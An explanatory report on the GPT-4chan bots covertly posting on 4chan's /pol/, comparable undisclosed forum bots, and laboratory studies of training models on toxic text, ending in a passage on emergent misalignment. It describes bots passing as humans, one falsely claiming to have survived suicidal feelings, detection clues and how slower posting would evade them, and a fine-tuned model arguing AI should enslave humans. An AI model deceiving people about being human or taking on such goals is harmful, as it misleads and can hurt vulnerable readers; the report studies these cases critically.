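Input's *This AI posted on 4chan for days before being unmasked* gives the lowest number, about 1,500 posts in the first 24 hours. This could be the first bot's output on the day it ran alone, since it matches the later average per bot. It could also be an error, because The Next Web printed "15,00", which must have meant 15,000 but which another writer could easily have misread as 1,500.

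Kilcher is the only source for the number of bots, the length of each run, the number of threads and the share of the board's traffic. Critics relied on him too. When Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, tweeted that the model had posted over 30,000 vile comments, she noted that the number came from him.

An outsider with saved copies of the threads could check part of it by counting posts with a Seychelles flag, because so small a country presumably has few /pol/ users. This count might not include the other nine bots. The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022) reports that Kilcher made "the bots" appear to post from the Seychelles, but he said in the video that most users did not realise that the Seychelles poster "was not alone". Kilcher's logs would show whether the other bots had different flags or users mistook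 ten bots for one person.

It is also unclear how many of the posts were abusive. According to Vee, the video shows only the model's most harmless output. Kilcher promised the raw material in an extra video, but the link was a rickroll, a prank that sends people to a Rick Astley song.

Cramer prompted the model with harmless tweets four times, and three of the replies were objectionable. One was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion she opened on the model's download page, she estimated from these results that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. Four trials are far too few for such an estimate, and the bots were answering /pol/ threads, not harmless tweets. Kilcher told Vice, without giving figures, that his bots wrote "by far the mildest, most timid content" on 4chan. If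 their posts resembled the archive, where 37% of posts scored above 0.5 on Perspective API, about 11,000 would have scored that high. The choice of threads and the sampling settings could have made the true number higher or lower.

### How users recognised the bot

Users first noticed the poster's Seychelles flag. They nicknamed the poster "seychelles anon" and opened threads to work out who it was. The account posted about once a minute, day and night, which nobody could do without help, but users had explanations other than a bot. Some suspected a government agent, and Vee notes that the board sees federal agents as a constant threat. Mellor quotes a user who thought there were too many posts for one person and suspected a team that was there "for a reason".

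Others were sure that the poster was human because it didn't respond like a bot. According to Input, one of them noted that it had mentioned its wife. That would have been a fair argument against older bots that repeat fixed phrases, but a language model will mention a wife because people in its training data do. The Gradient observed that even the users who concluded it was a bot did not mention language models. ChatGPT would not be released for another six months, and few people outside the field knew what such a program could write.

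The bot's remarks about itself were also a weakness. Kilcher told The Verge that users had wondered why somebody from the Seychelles was making "somewhat incoherent statements about themselves". A bot that reads only the current thread has no record of what it has claimed elsewhere, so it can easily claim to have a wife in one thread and to be single in the next.

The Next Web and Mellor report that empty replies eventually exposed the bot. Real /pol/ users often reply with a picture and no text. These replies are blank in the archive, which has no pictures, so the model learned to produce blank replies. The bot could not post pictures, so its blank replies contained nothing. The Gradient and Input put more weight on how often it posted. Both clues probably mattered, since a team of people could also have posted that often, while a long series of blank posts looked like a fault in a program.

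Kilcher said this took about two days. Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* also cites him as saying that many users noticed only one of the bots. Users may not have looked closely at the others. Many posts on /pol/ never get a direct reply, so a bot can go unnoticed there without passing for human.

After Kilcher turned the bots off, users kept accusing each other of being bots for days. "I’m not even sure I’m not a bot anymore," one wrote, according to Input. Kilcher said that "Seychelles" had become general slang on the board. The accusations are the clearest sign that the bots changed how people on /pol/ treated each other, but nobody compared them with how common such accusations were before. Kilcher called bots "completely expected" on /pol/, and users who expect bots will sometimes accuse each other of being one.

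A Reddit user asked whether the ten bots had also talked to each other. They probably did at times, since they wrote a tenth of the board's posts, and one bot's text would then have shaped another's because the bots read posts as input when writing replies. Another commenter joked that any dataset from those days was now tainted. The bots' 30,000 posts would make up only about 0.02% of an archive as large as the one Kilcher used. But bot posts would be a tenth of the text in a collection from the busiest day, and a researcher would need Kilcher's logs to remove them reliably.

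### What Kilcher published and what he withheld

In the video's chapter list, disclaimers take up 50 seconds and events on the board take up seven minutes. Along with the video, Kilcher published the code for running the model on a server and the trained model itself, which he put on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He also published the model card and results from standard tests, and emphasized the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

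A demonstration site let anyone try the model in a browser. It displayed the warning "This thing is vile", Boing Boing (2022) reported. One visitor typed "hi" and got a rant about illegal immigrants and Black Americans. Another typed "The meaning of life" and got an encouraging paragraph about happiness and overcoming obstacles. A Reddit commenter attributed the second reply to GPT-J's original training, which is plausible because fine-tuning changes a model's outputs without erasing everything it learned before.

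The model card suggests using GPT-4chan to study anonymous forums and to detect toxic text. For detection, a researcher would compare how likely a text x is under the two models:

score(x) = log P(x | GPT-4chan) − log P(x | GPT-J)

A high score means that training on /pol/ made the model more likely to produce the text. The model card reports promising first results without any training on labelled examples of toxicity. The method could in principle catch code words that Perspective misses, because the model learned them from the people who use them. But it measures how much a text resembles /pol/ posts, so it would also give high scores to the board's harmless slang and low scores to abuse written in a style that /pol/ users don't use.

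The card strongly recommends against using the model in a real-world setting unless its behaviour is well understood and strict limits are in place. Kilcher, who had already deployed the model, likewise said at the end of the video that it "isn't ready to be deployed anywhere", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. In his defence, he told Vice he had limited the time and the number of posts.

Kilcher withheld the posting program, which he described to The Verge as "engineering-wise the hard part". The Verge pointed out that someone who could code might have rebuilt the bots from the published model. People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face disabled access, and several of them shared copies elsewhere. Kilcher's model card disclaims any connection with such copies, but it lists checksums, short codes calculated from the model files, that people can use to check that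 a copy is unaltered.

Kilcher released the model publicly but offered the logs of the bots' exchanges with users only to AI researchers who contacted him. The logs matter more for studying how people react to bots, because anyone with the archive and GPT-J could train a similar model, but the bots' three days on the board can't be repeated.

### Kilcher's stated aims

Input reports that Kilcher, in the video, traced the idea to Elon Musk's claim that Twitter had far more bots than the company's estimate of 5%, which had made him wonder how much bots were driving online discussion. Musk's claim may explain the timing better than the idea's origin, because his public dispute with Twitter over the estimate dates from mid-May 2022, while the project took roughly three months, according to messages on Kilcher's Discord server that The Gradient summarised.

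According to those messages, Kilcher at first wanted to write a paper about the deployment as a sort of Turing test, a test of whether people can tell a machine's writing from a person's. He later dropped the plan, and the press didn't report it. The deployment as he described it would have made a weak test anyway, since nobody asked users to judge particular posts and there was no simpler bot for comparison.

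A comparison would have mattered, because people can mistake very simple programs for humans. One Reddit commenter recalled a bot on the chat network EFnet that picked out a rare word in a message, searched old chat logs for that word and posted a line that contained it. The commenter said the bot convinced dozens of people that it was a real person.

When reporters contacted Kilcher in June, he called the project "a prank and light-hearted trolling" and stressed that he was a YouTuber, not an academic. He gave Vice one scientific reason for releasing the model, that others should be able to reproduce his test results. That doesn't explain why he had the model post on 4chan, since he could have run the tests without posting anything there. When Cramer asked on the model's page why he had let it write 30,000 unfiltered posts, he answered that the page was the wrong place for that discussion.

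The Discord messages are probably better evidence of Kilcher's aims than the interviews, because he and his collaborators wrote many of them before the criticism began. Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote The Gradient's account and had criticised Kilcher on Twitter, found that most of the messages dealt with technical details and the TruthfulQA results. The group had to some extent expected AI ethics researchers to react badly, but Kurenkov found no written discussion of possible harm, though he cautioned that people might have discussed it in voice calls. He concluded that Kilcher had acted partly out of curiosity and had either wanted to provoke people or known that he would. Money seems not to have been a direct motive, as Kilcher did not run ads on the video.

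Kilcher called the project a prank, but hundreds of researchers still condemned the deployment in an open letter later that month. He maintained that nobody had shown any actual harm. But he told The Verge that if he had to criticise himself, it would mostly be for starting the project at all, since he could have spent the time on something equally influential that did the community more good.

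## Case reports: hobbyist forum bots and later models trained on 4chan

Kilcher's prank had a forerunner almost forty years earlier. In 1984, a user called Mark V. Shaney was posting in net.singles, a group for single people on Usenet, the network of discussion groups that came before web forums. Shaney was a Bell Labs program that built its messages from other people's posts using a Markov chain, the statistical method its name puns on. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) counts it among the very first systems to spread "AI slop". Shaney's posts were nonsensical rather than abusive, but like GPT-4chan, it posted among the people whose language it had copied and did not disclose that it was a program.

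### Mark V. Shaney on Usenet

Rob Pike, a programmer at Bell Labs, first tried a similar joke by hand. He opened a newsgroup for bad jokes called net.suicide, and at its peak nine of its ten frequent posters were invented characters. Some users took it for a genuine forum. Running it was too much work, so Pike deleted the group. To automate the joke, his colleague Bruce Ellis wrote the bot using Markov chain code by Don P. Mitchell.

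A Markov chain chooses the next word by looking only at the last few words, in Shaney's case two. Suppose the whole newsgroup consisted of these two sentences:

I went to the party alone. She came to the party late.

The program records which word followed each pair of words. After "I went" came "to", after "went to" came "the", and after "to the" came "party" both times. But "the party" led once to "alone" and once to "late", so the program picks each of them half the time. If it starts with "I went", it writes either the original sentence or "I went to the party late", which nobody had written. In general:

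P(w | u, v) = (number of times u v w occurs) / (number of times u v occurs with a word after it)

Here u and v are the last two words and w is a candidate for the next one. A language model makes the same kind of prediction but uses much more of the earlier text. Every three consecutive words in a Shaney message came from somebody's post, so the phrases sounded human, but the message as a whole wandered. One post from November 1984 drifted from the presidential election to the price of dumplings.

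Language Log doubts that the bot was this simple, because Markov models of the time usually adjusted their counts to allow for word combinations that had not yet occurred. But *Generating random text* (The Go Authors, 2011) reproduces a program from a textbook that Pike co-wrote, and that program uses a plain table of which words followed which. The textbook also credits Shaney in its acknowledgements, so the simple description is probably right.

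Readers disagreed about what Shaney was. In a 1989 column in Scientific American, A. K. Dewdney wrote that serious users of the group had sensed satire and wanted someone to "pull the plug". Others asked whether it was a secret artificial intelligence project. At least a few people believed in Mark. Pike (2025) recalled in *Mark V Shaney*, a message to a Unix history mailing list, that some net.singles users planning a dinner during a computing conference asked whether Mark was coming and would like to join them. He had been asked about a story in which an angry reader drove across several states to Bell Labs to confront Shaney, and he thought the dinner invitation was probably its origin. Pike was relying on his memory of an event about forty years earlier, but he was one of the few people in a position to know.

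### Forums built for bots

In June 2015, a Reddit administrator known as Deimorz launched SubredditSimulator, which used the same method in public. Each of its bots imitated one of Reddit's separate forums, called subreddits. By September there were more than 250 bots, according to Know Your Meme's *Subreddit Simulator*. The Daily Dot reported that nearly 70,000 people had subscribed and that Deimorz did not let them interfere with the bots. People discussed the results in a separate forum.

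The bots drew on current posts, so abuse elsewhere on Reddit soon reached the simulator. In the simulator's first week, Reddit banned several subreddits for harassment, including one devoted to mocking fat people, and users filled the site with insults in protest. Vice's *Even the bots on this Reddit simulator are full of hate today* found the bots producing garbled fat-shaming and attacks on Ellen Pao, then Reddit's chief executive. Confining bots to a sandbox forum keeps readers from being deceived but doesn't protect real people whom the bots insult by name.

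Another Reddit user built SubSimulatorGPT2, which replaced the Markov chains with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and drew press attention in 2019. For each subreddit, the creator fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on up to about 500,000 comments. The training text marked where each comment began and ended, whether it was an opening post or a reply, and which comment it answered, so the models could learn how threads are structured, much as GPT-4chan later did.

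To build a thread, the creator's program had one subreddit's model write an opening post. The program then fed that post to the same model or to other subreddits' models to generate replies, and fed those replies back in to generate more. The project eventually covered 130 subreddits, with a new thread every 20 to 30 minutes. In January 2020, a single, larger model trained on all the subreddits together replaced the separate ones.

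Engadget's *This AI-powered subreddit has been simulating the real thing for years* (2019) describes a thread in which the bot for a meme forum wrote about cutting its warehouse workers' Christmas bonus. The atheism bot answered with a rant against Donald Trump, while the board games bot was more supportive. The simulated subreddits ranged from r/cats to r/theredpill, a forum hostile to feminism, so the project included models of communities with a lot of abuse. But the r/theredpill bot posted in the simulator, to readers who had come to look at bots.

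People could join in on a later offshoot, r/SubSimulatorGPT2Interactive. For *The Imperial Haiku Commission Approves This Message*, Whelan-Shamy and Carlon (2023) observed the community and read its threads. The title refers to a commission that one bot invented in a post. Other bots repeated the name and commented on it until it became part of the forum's lore. No human had introduced the phrase. It spread through a harmless feedback loop in which the bots read each other's posts at run time. A slur or a false accusation could spread in the same way.

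The forum welcomed bots, but its moderators required makers to have them verified, and they removed hateful posts and bots. One bot, u/Uncle-Joe-Bot, was trained on r/The_Donald, r/Incels and two other subreddits, and was banned in 2020.

Hobbyists could make such a bot with little equipment. The instructions for *ssi-bot*, a free framework for the interactive forum, recommend 6 to 10 megabytes of training text for the smallest GPT-2 model. A maker could train it on a free Google service and run it on an old laptop. The framework came with a toxicity classifier and a list of words that would block a post. Its instructions warn that Reddit had banned bots together with their owners' personal accounts, and might do so even when only the moderators had seen the offensive text. They advise makers to choose safe training text. They also point out that a remark about Nazis may be fine in a history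 forum and offensive elsewhere, so a bot can cause trouble by repeating one community's talk in another.

### The GPT-3 account on r/AskReddit

Around the start of October 2020, an account called thegentlemetre spent more than a week answering questions on r/AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million users. GPT-3 wrote the answers, which weren't labelled as machine-written. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports that the bot posted once a minute. A week at that rate would produce about 10,000 posts, but the article mentions only hundreds still on the site. Unless Reddit deleted most of the posts, the average rate must have been much lower, and the bot probably posted in bursts.

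The Reddit bot's speed gave it away, as GPT-4chan's later did. Gizmodo reported that long replies sometimes appeared within a minute of the question. The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* quotes a user who asked how anyone could write "so many large, deep posts so rapidly". Philip Winston, a software engineer, saw that remark, read the account's posts and thought they resembled GPT-3's writing. He took his suspicion to a GPT-3 forum, where another user recognised the style of Philosopher AI, an app that ran on the model. One answer contained the stray label "Phil. AI:" twice. The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed that the text came from his app and repaired its bot detection, and the posts stopped. Ayfer could stop them without finding the bot's operator because the text passed through his app.

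Many of the account's answers were harmless, including a popular story about people living in elevator shafts, but some promoted conspiracy theories. In one thread, a user asked formerly suicidal people for advice. The bot replied that it had often felt suicidal and that the support of its parents, teachers and friends had kept it alive. The answer received 157 upvotes and several heartfelt replies.

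The advice itself was not dangerous, since many people would say that family and friends helped them. But the thread asked for the experience of people who had survived, and the bot had none. Readers who took comfort from the answer or offered sympathy were relying on an invented experience. Nobody seems to have asked them afterwards how they felt, so the case is good evidence of deception on a sensitive subject but poor evidence about lasting harm. GPT-3's general training, without imitation of a particular community, was enough for the bot to pass as an ordinary member for a week.

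### Models trained on 4chan in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4chan had few serious successors for some time. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, the pseudonymous developer v2ray gave this as the reason for making two new models, with 8 and 24 billion parameters. v2ray also thought it would be fun to talk to an imitation of 4chan and get instant replies without visiting the site, and suggested that researchers could study the site's content by probing the models. A user names a board and writes an opening post, and the model writes the replies.

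Despite the name, the data comes entirely from boards other than /pol/, mostly from 2023 posts, and v2ray's *4chan* dataset is under one gigabyte. v2ray reports in *GPT4chan 24B* that training took about five passes through the data. Kilcher's model took one, so this model is more likely to repeat a post word for word.

Anyone can download the models. Featherless' *GPT4chan-24B* (2025), a hosting company's page, dates the larger one to February 2025 and lists its licence as MIT, which allows almost any use. The developer, v2ray, asks people to moderate the output before putting it online, and so evidently expected some of it to be posted. The model card's terms are mostly jokes. Users agree to donate their souls and promise not to use the model for "Dead internet theory", the idea that bots now write most of what people read online. If taken seriously, that promise would rule out what Kilcher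 did, but enforcement seems unlikely. There is no known documented case of anyone posting the models' output back to 4chan.

The Assistant Pepe models, by a developer called SicariusSicariiStuff, answer a user's questions in the style of 4chan rather than simulating a whole thread. *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (SicariusSicariiStuff, 2026) describes the aim as more helpfulness and more "shitposting" (deliberately absurd or provocative posting), with less positivity. Featherless dates *Assistant_Pepe_8B* to January 2026, *Assistant_Pepe_70B* to March and *Assistant_Pepe_32B* to May.

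Their training data is less clear. AI-Radar's *4chan e llm dati sporchi possono migliorare le consegne*, a short news summary, reports that the 8B version was trained on an extended dataset derived from 4chan. The developer's card for the 70B version mentions "4chan data" when discussing the model's surprisingly good test results, but doesn't name the boards or give the amount. Anyone can download the models or pay Featherless to run them, and another user has uploaded a second copy of the 70B version. SicariusSicariiStuff (2026), in *Assistant_Pepe_32B*, lists shitposting first among the intended uses, followed by creative writing, brainstorming and chat. Shitposting normally needs an audience, so some users may well post the output in forums, but there is no documented case of that either.

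Yotsuba, which frzr-labs presents as an improved version of Kilcher's idea for research and experimentation, is the closest to a second GPT-4chan. The developers started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, and continued its pretraining on more than two million threads from the /pol/ archive that Kilcher had used. The full archive has 3.3 million threads, so their cleaning may have removed as much as a third of them. To keep the dataset large, they left in threads that make little sense without their pictures, which they suspect makes the model less coherent. Yotsuba did worse on TruthfulQA than the model it was built from, whereas GPT-4chan had done better than its own base model.

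Access is much more restricted than for the other models. People must give their contact details, and frzr-labs decides case by case, accepting only "verifiably legitimate researchers, institutions and safety engineering teams". The model card links to a website where visitors can try the model, so these rules may restrict access to the files more than to the output.

#### Yotsuba's licence

The licence forbids showing the model's output to people without their prior consent. This includes sending it to someone, having the model talk to people, and posting the output in a public space, whether by hand or automatically. Passing on the model itself also requires consent. To consent, everyone involved must read and acknowledge a warning about offensive content before they see anything.

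Nobody could repeat Kilcher's deployment under these terms, because an open, anonymous board has no way to collect agreement from everyone who might read a thread. Labelling each post would not help, because readers would see the label and the post together. Read strictly, the licence would also forbid a simulator like the ones on Reddit unless visitors first clicked through a warning, and perhaps a research paper that printed examples of the output. GPT-4chan's model card, by contrast, only recommended against deployment.

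The licence binds only people who accept it. If somebody leaked the files, a stranger who downloaded them could ignore it, although the case-by-case review gives frzr-labs a list of who had them first. The licence also protects only readers, and the people who wrote the /pol/ posts get no say in whether a model imitates them.

#### The search for further cases

Other people have made similar models. Exulan's *Packed /pol/ threads and greentext* offers training data from a /pol/ archive covering 2014 to 2025 and a small add-on model for Qwen3-8B. Users only have to accept a set of terms, a much weaker restriction than Yotsuba's, though Exulan warns that the material is unsuitable for an unmoderated public service. Delta-Vector's *Hamanasu 4B* describes a model trained on logs from 4chan, Bluesky and Discord, which the developer calls a "highly dumb chat partner". Featherless' *qwen2.5-fourchan_s67_lr1em05_r32_a64_e1*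 (2026) describes a model that its maker deliberately trained badly for research. bob24uda's *DuogDuog AI* describes a model built from about 1.7 million chat messages from a live-streaming channel, which writes jokes like those viewers make about what the streamer says. None of these projects reports posting anything back into the source community.

Exulan's data may include some of GPT-4chan's posts. It is a selection from an archive that covers May 2022, when Kilcher's bots were active, and Exulan doesn't mention removing bot posts. If any were selected, the new model has learned from an older model's posts on the board they both imitate, though there would be far too few to change how it writes.

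Grok, which xAI trained partly on posts from X, is the only known case from 2025 or 2026 of a model that learned from a toxic community and then posted there. A University of Zurich research team ran the best-known covert bots of those years, which Willison criticised, on r/changemyview, a well-moderated debating forum.

The lack of reports of later bots like GPT-4chan is weak evidence that there haven't been any. People know about GPT-4chan's days on /pol/ mainly because Kilcher made a video about them. Language models have since improved, several are free to download, and an operator who posted only a few times an hour would avoid the high posting rate that exposed both GPT-4chan and the r/AskReddit account.

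### What readers knew and what they could do

| Case | Were readers told? | Could they leave? | Did the bot enter the community it imitated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark V. Shaney | No | Only by skipping its posts or leaving net.singles | Yes |
| SubredditSimulator and SubSimulatorGPT2 | Yes | Yes, at no cost | No, the bots posted in a sandbox forum |
| r/AskReddit account | No | Only by blocking the account or leaving the forum | No, it imitated no particular community |
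| GPT-4chan | Only afterwards | Only by leaving /pol/ | Yes |
| 4chan models of 2025 and 2026 | Yes, in the known uses | Yes, by closing the program | No documented case |

Readers can choose to avoid a bot only if they know it is one, so the freedom to leave meant little in the covert cases. That freedom also depended on the forum's design. Users of net.singles who realized Mark V. Shaney was a bot could skip any post under that name, but users of /pol/ had no username by which to recognize a bot's posts.

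Leaving is also harder for some people than for others. Someone who leaves a thread about surviving suicide because a bot might be in it gives up the answers people wrote there, whereas someone bored with a simulator loses nothing by closing it.

How much harm a bot did depended more on what it wrote, and to whom, than on whether it joined the community it imitated. Mark V. Shaney posted among the people it imitated and mostly caused confusion, whereas the r/AskReddit account imitated no community and posted the most troubling lie of any of these bots.

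Being open with readers about a bot doesn't help the people it imitates. *User_Simulator*, a Reddit bot whose name indicates what it does, reads up to 1,000 of one person's comments and writes new ones in that person's style whenever somebody summons it. Whoever summons it can choose whether the person being imitated gets a notification.

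## Controlled experiments: what toxic forum text does to a model

GPT-4chan was trained on /pol/ posts and then replied to /pol/ threads, so its posts on the board can't show how much of the abuse came from the training and how much from the threads. Researchers can separate these influences in the laboratory by controlling which text a model trains on and which text it answers.

### Ordinary chatbots answering /pol/ posts

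In an early experiment, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) tested the influence of the posts alone. Their paper, *Why So Toxic?*, describes giving /pol/ archive posts to two public chatbots that had not been fine-tuned on 4chan. BlenderBot-small was trained on conversations meant to teach empathy and general knowledge, and TwitterBot on tweets. Both were also trained on a large collection of Reddit comments.

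Perspective API gave the /pol/ posts an average toxicity score of 0.346. BlenderBot-small's replies averaged 0.194 and TwitterBot's 0.176, so both bots' replies were less toxic on average than the posts they answered. Their replies to posts from four Reddit forums were less toxic still, averaging 0.10 to 0.14, while the Reddit posts averaged 0.21 to 0.26.

A toxic post made a toxic reply more likely, though not by much for BlenderBot-small. If a Perspective score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic, TwitterBot wrote toxic replies to about 15% of the toxic posts and 4% of the others. For BlenderBot-small, the rates were 11% and 7%. Many of the low-scoring posts that drew a toxic reply from BlenderBot-small were about race, gender or politics. Perspective misses coded hate, so it probably scored some of those posts too low.

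Both bots are small and primitive by current standards. They also answered one post at a time, so the experiments don't show whether toxicity would build up over repeated rounds.

### Pretraining on 4chan text

For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, four researchers at Harvard pretrained small language models on mixtures of clean and toxic text. They used the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every model got the same amount of clean text, from a filtered web collection called C4. The researchers added 4chan text in steps of five percentage points, from 0% to 25%, and trained each mixture twice from different random starting points. The mixtures ranged in size from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

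The amount of clean text stayed constant, so a shortage of it can't explain any damage. But the models trained on 4chan text also got more text overall. The researchers don't describe a model that got the same amount of extra clean text instead, so some of the benefits they found could come from more training.

They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two standard sets. ToxiGen contains benign and hostile statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic completions. Without any treatment, the models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan rose from 0% to 20%. But a moderate amount of 4chan text improved their results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and they became steadily better at recognising toxic text.

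### Probes and entanglement

As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that later layers take as input. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property of the text from these numbers. For a list of activations a, it calculates

w · a + b

and classes the text as toxic if the result is above zero. Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b. If such a simple rule works well, the model represents toxicity along a consistent direction, given by w.

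The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They used 8,960 human-labelled ToxiGen texts and kept back a fifth for testing. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. However, the 4chan model had more heads with unusually accurate probes, and steering needs only the best heads.

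The proposed explanation is that toxicity becomes less entangled with other features, meaning other concepts or properties of text. A model has to represent far more features than its activations have dimensions, so their directions overlap. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* defines the entanglement of a feature i as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

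Each v is the direction of a feature, scaled to length 1. A feature's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. Three features in a plane, for example, can at best lie 60° apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5.

If toxic text is rare in the training data, toxicity may share much of its direction with an unrelated, more common feature, in which case suppressing toxicity also damages that feature. The researchers tested this on a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions. Features they made rare were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as they added examples. For the Olmo models, they report probe accuracy, which supports the explanation only indirectly.

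### Steering toxicity away

Steering changes the activations while the model is writing:

a′ = a − αv

Here v is the direction for toxicity and α is the strength of the change. The researchers steered 30 heads at three strengths. Since steering can also make the model worse at ordinary writing, they measured its loss on web text, which is the average of −log P for the tokens that actually came next (lower is better). The toxicity scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

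| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

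At every strength, the steered 4chan model wrote less toxic text than the clean model. But the lowest toxicity scores came with a rise in loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the model typically gave the correct next token only a little over half as much probability as before.

Comparing models with a similar loss is fairer. The 4chan model under medium steering had a loss of 2.85, and the clean model under strong steering had a loss of 2.88. Of these two, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. Under weak steering, the 4chan model matched the medium-steered clean model on RealToxicityPrompts and had a lower loss. So the benefit is real, but smaller than it appears from the bottom row.

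Training data with about 10% 4chan text gave the best result. With more, the steered models became more toxic again, though they were still less toxic than the clean model. The researchers tried 25% only to make sure they had not missed the best share, which they expect to differ for other models.

Other treatments also worked better on the model trained with 4chan text. With a prompt asking for respectful language, the 10% model scored 29.1 on ToxiGen and the clean model 32.1. The gap was larger with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. There the scores were 27.5 and 38.9. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers made little difference. The researchers also tested the strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to get harmful answers. These succeeded 46% of the time with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts, which could be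 chance.

Perspective scored the toxicity in all these tests except the attacks, so a steered model could still write hateful text in /pol/'s code words and get a low score.

These results do not vindicate GPT-4chan. Kilcher trained the model on the archive last and did nothing afterwards to suppress what it had learned. His bots therefore resemble the untreated models, which became more toxic when trained on more 4chan text. All the text in his last training stage came from /pol/, far above the 25% share that the researchers called exaggerated. Steering works only if the operator turns it on, and an operator who wants a bot to sound like /pol/ has no reason to do so.

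### Whether GPT-4chan was "more truthful"

Kilcher claimed a different benefit, calling his model "more truthful, yes more truthful, than any other GPT out there", as quoted in AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. According to the ykilcher model card, the model "significantly" outperforms GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA.

In the multiple-choice version of the test, each question has one true answer and several false ones, and the model's choice is the answer it assigns the highest probability. Because the false answers are popular, a model that has learned people's misconceptions well can score worse than random guessing.

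Random guessing gets 22.6%, and all the models in Kilcher's comparison did worse. GPT-4chan chose the true answer 22.5% of the time. Kurenkov, writing in The Gradient, concluded that fine-tuning had probably made the model forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly. By this reasoning, training GPT-J on random strings would have improved its score even more. Kurenkov did not test this, but the scores alone are enough to rule out Kilcher's claim, because scoring no better than guessing is not evidence that a model can tell true answers from false ones.

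GPT-4chan also did better in the version of the test where a model writes its own answers. That version counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, even if it is irrelevant, and Kurenkov suspected that this had helped GPT-4chan. He added that the automatic grader, a version of GPT-3, had probably not been trained on answers like GPT-4chan's, which makes its grades less reliable.

Kilcher replied that he had wanted to show that the benchmark was flawed. Kurenkov knew of no place where Kilcher had presented the result that way, though Vee describes the video as criticising TruthfulQA. But two days after releasing the video, Kilcher defended his model to a critic on Twitter by pointing out that it was more truthful than GPT-3 "as measured by standard truthfulness benchmarks". The score doesn't support that defence if the benchmark is flawed.

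### Later models on the same test

Yotsuba, which was trained on the same archive, scored 48.54 on TruthfulQA, compared with 56.33 for its base model, Qwen 2.5 7B. These scores are based on the total probability a model assigns to all the true answers, so they are not comparable with GPT-4chan's 22.5%, which uses a different measure. frzr-labs attributes the drop to conspiracy theories and satire in the training text.

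Ordinary forum text can also lower a model's TruthfulQA score. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on posts from Moltbook, a site like Reddit where AI agents write almost all the posts, and, for comparison, on the same amount of text from Reddit. On the TruthfulQA measure that frzr-labs used, the Reddit versions fell from 56.4 to about 40, roughly twice Yotsuba's fall. The Qwen model was larger than Yotsuba's and already trained as an assistant, so the sizes of the two falls can't be compared closely. But the Reddit result means that a fall on TruthfulQA doesn't show that the training text was hateful or full of conspiracy theories.

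The Reddit result also suggests why GPT-4chan and Yotsuba moved in opposite directions. On the multiple-choice measure, the Qwen model fell from 36.6% to about 21%, which is near chance. Fine-tuning on forum posts seems to disrupt whatever a model had learned about such questions. This would lower the score of a model that started above chance, as Qwen did, but GPT-J started below chance, so its score was likely to rise.

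The maker of the Assistant Pepe models reports that training on 4chan data made a model smarter. According to *Assistant_Pepe_70B*, the model scored 35.25 for intelligence on the UGI benchmark, compared with 30.87 for the Llama 3.1 model it was built on. It also answered two trick questions correctly on the first attempt. One asks whether a man should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away (he has to drive, because the car must be there). AI-Radar relays a similar report that the 8B version beat its NVIDIA base model.

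Many things other than the 4chan text could explain these gains. The maker had several competing versions of the 70B model and chose one partly for its performance on puzzles, which favours lucky results. Two questions is also a very small sample, and the 32B version, trained on the same data, never got both right. Most importantly, the maker reports no comparison version trained the same way on ordinary forum posts.

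Yotsuba's comparison lacks that control too, but frzr-labs published both the good and the bad results from 14 tests. Yotsuba did worse than its base model on 12 of them. Its score fell most, by 8.52 points, on a mathematics test, and conspiracy theories are unlikely to have caused that drop.

### Whether hateful text makes a model harmful in general

A model trained on hateful posts will write hateful posts. It would be more worrying if the training also made it harmful on other subjects, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers have found that other training data can have this effect, which they call emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans.

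Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from the loss of a model's safeguards. Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests comply with malicious users but don't become broadly malicious themselves. Models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests, yet give harmful answers to innocent questions.

#### The "toxic persona"

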